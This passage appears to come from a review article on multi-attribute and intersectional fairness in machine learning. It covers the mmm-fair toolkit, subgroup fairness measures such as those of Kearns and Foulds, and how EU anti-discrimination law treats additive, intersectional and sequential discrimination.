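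Chen and Sarro's results give the idea some support. Across ten combinations of dataset and target attribute, trying to improve fairness for one attribute harmed fairness for the other less often when the two were more positively correlated. On Default, a dataset of credit-card customers with a slightly negative correlation between sex and age, fairness for the ignored attribute fell in about 80% of scenarios, compared with about 37% on Compas. However, all the correlations were close to zero, and two healthcare datasets with almost identical correlations gave different results, about 69% and 50%.

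The method also made a large difference. The share of scenarios in which fairness on the ignored attribute fell ranged from 22.5% to 88.3%, depending on the method. The highest figure came from Fair-SMOTE, which creates synthetic cases to balance the training data. Balancing the data by sex can leave it more unbalanced by race. Another method, reject option classification, takes the cases the classifier is least certain about and gives the favourable outcome to those in the unprivileged group. If sex is the target, many of these uncertain cases will be white women and non-white men. The women then gain favourable outcomes and the men lose them, which widens the racial gap.

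An updated test confirms that the effect on the ignored attribute depends heavily on the method. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, ran seven methods, two of them their own, on ten tasks with six types of model. Applying Fair-SMOTE to one attribute widened the gap in positive predictions on the other by 97%, and applying FairGenerate, which also creates synthetic data, widened it by 110%. The other five methods changed the ignored attribute's gaps by less than 4% on average, on all three fairness measures.

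Increases and decreases can cancel out in these averages. FairMask, one of the five, worsened fairness on the ignored attribute in half of Chen and Sarro's scenarios, though the effect was large in only 18% of them. The two studies are compatible if FairMask mostly causes small shifts in either direction. Single-attribute methods therefore don't all seriously worsen fairness on other attributes, but a user can't tell how those attributes were affected without measuring them.

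Research on other kinds of data has found similar side effects. In *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025), reducing the gender gap by 0.189 in a system that detects smiles in photographs raised the age gap by 0.033. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which studies the question in language models, cites work by Dang and colleagues in which the side effects depended on the method and, most of all, on the correlation between attributes.

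None of these studies tested MFBPP. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) didn't test it either in *Redefining Fairness*, though they compared their own decision-tree method for several attributes with two of the same rivals, MiniMax and FairLearn. On Compas, they report an accuracy of 0.82 for MiniMax and 0.79 for FairLearn, each 14 points above the figure Roy and colleagues give for the same method. The data or the set-up must differ, so these scores can't be used to compare their method with MFBPP indirectly. The evidence for MFBPP's advantage therefore comes mainly from its developers' own experiments.

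### The mmm-fair toolkit

The group's later toolkit, mmm-fair, is an open-source Python package that people can use without programming. The group presented it in Seoul in November 2025 at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich (2025) names the EU projects MAMMOth and STELAR as supporters in *MMM-Fair presented in the Demo Track at CIKM 2025*. MAMMOth aims to reduce discrimination on several attributes in tables, networks and combinations of media such as text and images. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, lists loan applications, identity verification and academic evaluation as the areas for MAMMOth's pilots.

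The 2022 algorithm measured unfairness only by error-rate gaps. The toolkit also offers demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and equal opportunity. The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In *FairRF* (2026), a comparison of methods for reducing bias, reweighting the training data for logistic regression did best on statistical parity. Adjusting the outputs of a random forest did best on the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and no method clearly won on equal opportunity.

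Users can train an AdaBoost-style model like MFBPP or a gradient-boosted model, which the documentation recommends. Gradient boosting adds each new tree to reduce a loss function, which here includes a penalty for unfairness. Each protected attribute has its own fairness gradient, the direction in which predictions would have to move to reduce that attribute's gap. The softmax weighting combines these gradients into one, and a parameter sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

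Swati and colleagues illustrate the process with a team at a financial institution. The team loads a dataset and looks at how the protected groups and their combinations are distributed. It then chooses the attributes and the definition of fairness, trains a set of candidate models in a single run and compares them on an interactive plot of the Pareto front. The team can then export its chosen model and the charts for an audit.

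A language model can explain the plots in a chat window, but it is not used for training or for calculating results. The toolkit computes the numbers first and passes a summary to the language model, which puts it into words. The interface shows the explanation beside the original plots and numbers so that users can check it. Users must supply their own access key from a commercial provider.

In this design, people choose among models that have already been trained. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) instead ask stakeholders to assign weights to eight measures of fairness and to accuracy before the optimisation, which then follows those weights, so stakeholders commit themselves before they know the results. The toolkit's users can see what they would give up with each compromise, but they can also pick whichever model suits them and justify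 the choice afterwards.

Swati and colleagues write that mmm-fair reduces disparities between groups on benchmark datasets "without sacrificing accuracy", but they print no scores, and their table comparing it with other toolkits covers only features. In 2022, MFBPP lost up to 10 points of accuracy. The gradient-boosted version is a different algorithm and may do better, but figures are needed to show that. Swati and colleagues say internal evaluations of the workflow were encouraging and usability studies are still to come. They also note that the toolkit handles only tabular data, relies on the user to name the protected attributes and best suits small to medium-sized analyses.

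They also say that it "reliably" uncovers intersectional biases, meaning biases against people who belong to a combination of groups. However, according to the toolkit's documentation for version 2.4.1, the training algorithm receives one column for each protected attribute, which marks every person as protected or non-protected, and it targets the "maximum group-level discrimination". Like MMM, it therefore compares only whole groups, and the documentation describes no constraint for subgroups such as non-white women. Subgroups appear in the first look at the data, and users can examine a finished model's performance on them after exporting it to the MAMMOth project's own software. Someone who wanted the training to protect non-white women could presumably add a column that marks them, but would have to identify every other combination that mattered and add a column for each.

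## People at the intersection of several attributes

A method that compares only whole groups misses more of some kinds of discrimination than others. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) compares what legal scholars and computer scientists mean by discrimination on several grounds. It uses three types of such discrimination from legal scholarship: additive, intersectional and sequential.

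### Three types of discrimination

Additive discrimination consists of separate disadvantages that add up. The paper's example is a minimum height for jobs in the security sector. Average height differs by sex and by nationality, so the rule excludes women more often than men and some nationalities more often than others. Women of the shorter nationalities fare worst, but one can still work out how much of their disadvantage goes with sex and how much with nationality. (The paper mostly calls this type "cumulative", which has nothing to do with AdaFair's cumulative fairness.)

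Intersectional discrimination can't be split into a separate disadvantage for each attribute. For example, some kindergartens in Germany have banned their teachers from wearing headscarves. The ban specifically affects Muslim women, and its effect is not the sum of one disadvantage for women and another for Muslims.

Sequential discrimination happens on several occasions. An older woman with a disability might face discrimination in the CV review because of her gender, in the assessment because of her disability, and in the interview because of her age. A court would usually look only at the final rejection.

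To write these types as formulas, Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi start with F, the difference between two groups' rates minus a tolerated amount. The rate can be the share of positive predictions or the share of correct ones, depending on the notion of fairness. The formulas for additive and intersectional discrimination differ only in whom they compare:

additive: F = combine(F for sex, F for race, F for age, …)

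intersectional: F = combine(F for young black women, F for old white men, …)

"Combine" means any operation that turns the list into one result, such as a sum or a maximum. MMM takes the largest gap over single attributes, so it is of the additive type. Young black women affect it only as members of the broader groups of women, black people and young people.

The sequential formula compares the groups' rates at stage T and also takes account of all earlier stages:

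F(T) = (non-protected group's rate / protected group's rate) − product over earlier stages t of 1 / (1 + F(t))

Suppose 80% of men and 50% of women pass the CV review, with no earlier disadvantage to correct. F is then 0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6. If the assessment passes men and women at the same rate, F is 1 − 1/1.6, or about 0.38, because equal treatment at this stage leaves the earlier loss in place. To bring F to zero in the interview, the employer would have to accept women at 2.2 times the men's rate. A factor of 1.6 would already give male and female applicants the same chance of being hired, but the formula is designed to penalise early discrimination heavily.

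In 2023 the three researchers knew of no work on sequential discrimination involving several attributes, and few datasets record each stage of a decision. MFBPP doesn't cover sequential discrimination either, because it makes one prediction per person.

### Fair to every group, unfair to subgroups

A model can treat all groups equally and still treat subgroups very differently. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi imagine that police detain 100 suspects in a drug raid and a model labels each one as a trafficker or innocent. The table shows how many it labels as traffickers.

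| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Black | 30 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| All | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The model flags exactly half of the men, half of the women, half of the black suspects and half of the white suspects, but it flags every white woman and no white man. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) and gave a simpler example, a classifier that labels only black men and white women as positive.

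The table counts positive predictions and MMM compares errors, but the same example works for MMM. Suppose that all 100 suspects are innocent, so every flag among them is a false positive, and that the data also include some real offenders, all of whom the model flags. The false positive rate is then 50% and the false negative rate 0% for every group defined by sex or race alone, so MMM is zero. Yet the false positive rate is 0% for white men and black women, 75% for black men and 100% for white women. MFBPP would not correct this in training, because there is no gap between the groups defined by sex or race alone.

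Such exact cancellation is unlikely in real data, but partial cancellation occurs. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) trained models to predict numerical scores, including the risk scores in Compas. The average error on Compas was almost the same for both racial groups overall, but it differed by race among women.

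### Too few people to measure

Comparing subgroups is the obvious remedy, but their number doubles with each two-valued attribute. Ten such attributes define 20 groups and 1,024 subgroups, many of them tiny or empty. In the Adult dataset, sex, race and age give eight subgroups. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi count 22,856 old white men, about 8,600 of them high earners, and 555 young black women, 9 of them high earners.

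If half the data went into a test set, as in the MFBPP experiments, the test set would contain four or five of the nine young black women who are high earners. Misclassifying one more of them would raise the subgroup's false negative rate by 20 to 25 points. Training would also depend on very few records, since a bonus for the subgroup's missed high earners would increase the weight of only four or five. The false positive rate is much easier to measure, because 546 of the young black women are low earners. A subgroup version of MMM might therefore work for false positives but fail for false negatives.

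Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi conclude that statistical fairness for subgroups, "by any measure", also ensures fairness for groups, and so addresses both intersectional and additive disparities. They still consider the additive approach useful when a lack of data makes the intersectional one practically impossible. By that standard, MMM is a reasonable choice for the high earners in the Adult dataset, but a poor one for large datasets with few attributes.

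The conclusion about subgroups follows from averaging. The false positive rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for young black women, old white women and so on, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. If subgroups' error rates differ by at most 5 points in each class, no group gap can exceed 5 points, and MMM is at most 0.05. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about exact equality of predictions. But "by any measure" is too strong, because the guarantee can fail for measures that weight gaps by subgroup size, such as the one by Kearns and colleagues.

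### Two ways to treat a small subgroup

Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population:

share of population × |overall positive rate − subgroup's positive rate| ≤ γ

γ is the amount of unfairness tolerated. In the drug raid, white women make up a fifth of the suspects and the model flags them 50 percentage points more often than average, so they score 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The other three subgroups also score 0.10, while each group defined by race or gender alone scores zero, so the measure detects unfairness that appears only in the subgroups.

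The measure works less well for small subgroups because it multiplies the gap in positive rates by the subgroup's share of the data. Young black women are 1.23% of the Adult dataset, and about 25% of everyone in it earns more than 50,000 dollars. A classifier that labelled about 25% of people as high earners, but no young black women, would score 0.0123 × 0.25, or about 0.003, and easily pass a threshold of 0.01.

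Kearns and colleagues accept this because a handful of people is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Without some limit, any imperfect classifier could also count as unfair to the "subgroup" of people it got wrong.

The size weighting also means that a group can fail even when all its subgroups pass. Suppose women are half the population and fall into four equal subgroups, each with a positive rate 8 points below average. Each subgroup scores 0.125 × 0.08 = 0.01 and just passes. Women as a whole score 0.04, and their positive rate is 16 points below men's. A developer who uses this measure has to check groups as well as subgroups.

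Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting subgroups by size plays down the minorities that intersectional fairness should protect. Their alternative, differential fairness, compares the probability of each outcome between every pair of subgroups, regardless of their size. The ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, so a smaller ε means a fairer model. They took the idea from an American guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8, which corresponds to ε = 0.22, as evidence of adverse impact. They also prove that an ε that holds for the subgroups holds for the larger groups that contain them.

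In the drug raid, the ratio between white women and white men is infinite. To avoid such results in small samples, Foulds and colleagues add a small number, α, to the count of each outcome. The choice of α can then dominate the result. If none of the four people in a subgroup gets a loan, their estimated rate is 1/6, or 17%, with α = 1, and 2.4% with α = 0.1. The first estimate is about two-thirds of the rate in a large subgroup where 25% get loans, and the second is about a tenth of it. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that α largely determines the measure's value when there are many protected attributes.

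Training for differential fairness also reduced performance on Adult. When Foulds and colleagues set the target to ε = 0, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1% and the F1-score from 0.60 to 0.47. The largest ratio between subgroups in the classifier's actual decisions fell only from about 8 to 5. The large drop in the F1-score suggests that performance worsened most on the rare class, which MFBPP was designed to avoid.

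### Newer methods for subgroups

Němeček and colleagues consider adding a column for each subgroup insufficient, because the columns multiply and each contains too few people. Their optimisation program instead finds a candidate classifier, then searches for the subgroup that this candidate treats worst. If the unfairness exceeds the threshold, the program adds a constraint for that subgroup and looks for a new classifier. Like MFBPP, the method focuses on the worst gap, but it searches all combinations of attributes.

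They tested the method on five sets of US census data from California. One has 12 protected attributes and 56 million possible subgroups, yet no run on any dataset needed more than 47 constraints. Accuracy was only modestly lower than that of a model trained without fairness constraints. On new data, unfairness slightly exceeded the threshold but was mostly less than 1.5 times the threshold.

These results required heavy computation, with simple linear models taking up to four hours to train. Kearns and colleagues had proved that even checking a finished classifier for unfair subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case. The method also uses Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure, so it still misses very small subgroups. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the technical approach.

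Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the prediction loss during training whenever the predictions depend statistically on the protected attributes taken together. This avoids having to list subgroups. The attributes can have many values or be continuous, so age, for example, doesn't have to be split into "young" and "old".

In their test on Compas, requiring fairness only between white and non-white people shrank the gap between those two groups, but differences among the non-white groups remained. MFBPP's two-valued attributes could hide similar differences. However, the penalty enforces equal predictions and, unlike MMM, doesn't compare error rates.

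Ntoutsi has also worked with attributes that have more than two values. *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (Ghodsi, Seyedi and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, divides social networks into demographically balanced communities but uses only one attribute per network.

### What the law requires

EU law on discrimination between private parties covers a fixed list of grounds: racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Someone who suffers additive discrimination can bring a claim on each ground, and a court can review the whole complaint, though it may underestimate the harm. When a court considers each ground separately, it tends to miss intersectional claims.

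Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi report that the European Court of Justice has mostly avoided the issue of intersectional discrimination and has resisted treating it as a separate type. They cite the case of Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin. His pension scheme provided for a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60, and Irish law did not allow same-sex couples to do either until he was past that age. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone, and declined to find any based on the two combined. Some national laws go further, such as Spain's, which has explicitly covered intersectional discrimination since 2022.

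MMM also examines one attribute at a time, much as this court has handled claims. A company could use it to look for disparities that a claimant might raise under a single ground, but it would not help someone in Parris's position.

The law gives even less guidance on trade-offs. The more attributes and subgroups a developer includes, the more likely it is that helping one will harm another, which also happened in the experiments on single-attribute methods. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi find no clear legal rule for such cases beyond a general balancing of rights. EU law protects some grounds more strictly than others, but they doubt that lawmakers meant this ranking to settle direct conflicts between groups. MFBPP works on the largest gap first, whoever it affects. The developers' choice of this rule is defensible but has no particular legal basis.

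All these methods need data on protected attributes, and EU data protection law restricts the use of some of the most relevant kinds, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. In 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the three researchers hoped that it would make such data easier to use against bias. Article 10(5) of the Act as adopted in 2024 allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. As Němeček and colleagues note, the Act requires measures against "possible biases" without defining them, so developers must choose between group and subgroup measures themselves.

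### Whether finer subgroups are enough

Some critics think that even a perfect subgroup measure would be inadequate. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi discuss a 2022 philosophical analysis in which Youjin Kong criticised researchers for pursuing intersectional fairness only by splitting people into ever smaller subgroups. On this view, intersectionality concerns the social structures that disadvantage black women, for example, and treating race and sex as fixed properties of individuals can reproduce the hierarchies that fairness research is meant to reduce.

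The objection matters in practice because MMM treats recorded outcomes as correct. Foulds and colleagues give the example of predicting students' grades for college admissions. If poverty and racism have lowered some students' grades, a model can predict those grades with equal error rates for every group and still pass the disadvantage on. Subgroup error rates wouldn't reveal this either. Demographic parity, which the toolkit offers, doesn't rely on recorded outcomes, but it cannot show what caused a difference.

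In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, presented in 2025, Kanubala and Valera tested whether existing subgroup measures can separate additive from intersectional bias. For two attributes, they define the interaction as the rate for black women, minus the rate for white women, minus the rate for black men, plus the rate for white men. Bias is additive if the interaction is zero, and purely intersectional if the interaction is non-zero but there is no overall difference by sex or race. The drug raid is purely intersectional, because the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0.75 + 0 = −1.75 and both overall differences are zero.

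They generated five artificial sets of 10,000 loan decisions, with no bias, bias on one attribute, additive bias, intersectional bias, or both additive and intersectional bias. Four measures, including the one by Kearns and colleagues, gave higher scores to the additive data than to the intersectional data, and the highest to the combination. The scores rose as the interaction grew stronger, so the measures can detect intersectional bias. But they rose in the same way for additive bias, so a score alone isn't enough to identify which kind is present. The remedy depends on the kind, since improving the treatment of women in general helps against additive bias but would do nothing for the white women in the drug raid.

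The evidence that the measures respond less to intersectional bias is weaker. Kanubala and Valera set the strength of each bias through coefficients in a formula, so the gaps in loan approvals may differ in size between the two datasets. Their intersectional data also don't quite match their definition, because changing the outcome only for black women also lowers the average for women and for black people.

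They did not test MMM. On their intersectional data, comparing approval rates between whole groups would still show about half of black women's disadvantage, because half of the women and half of the black applicants are black women. MMM would probably pick up part of such a bias too, if it led to different error rates. It fails completely only when the subgroups' differences cancel out, as in the drug raid.
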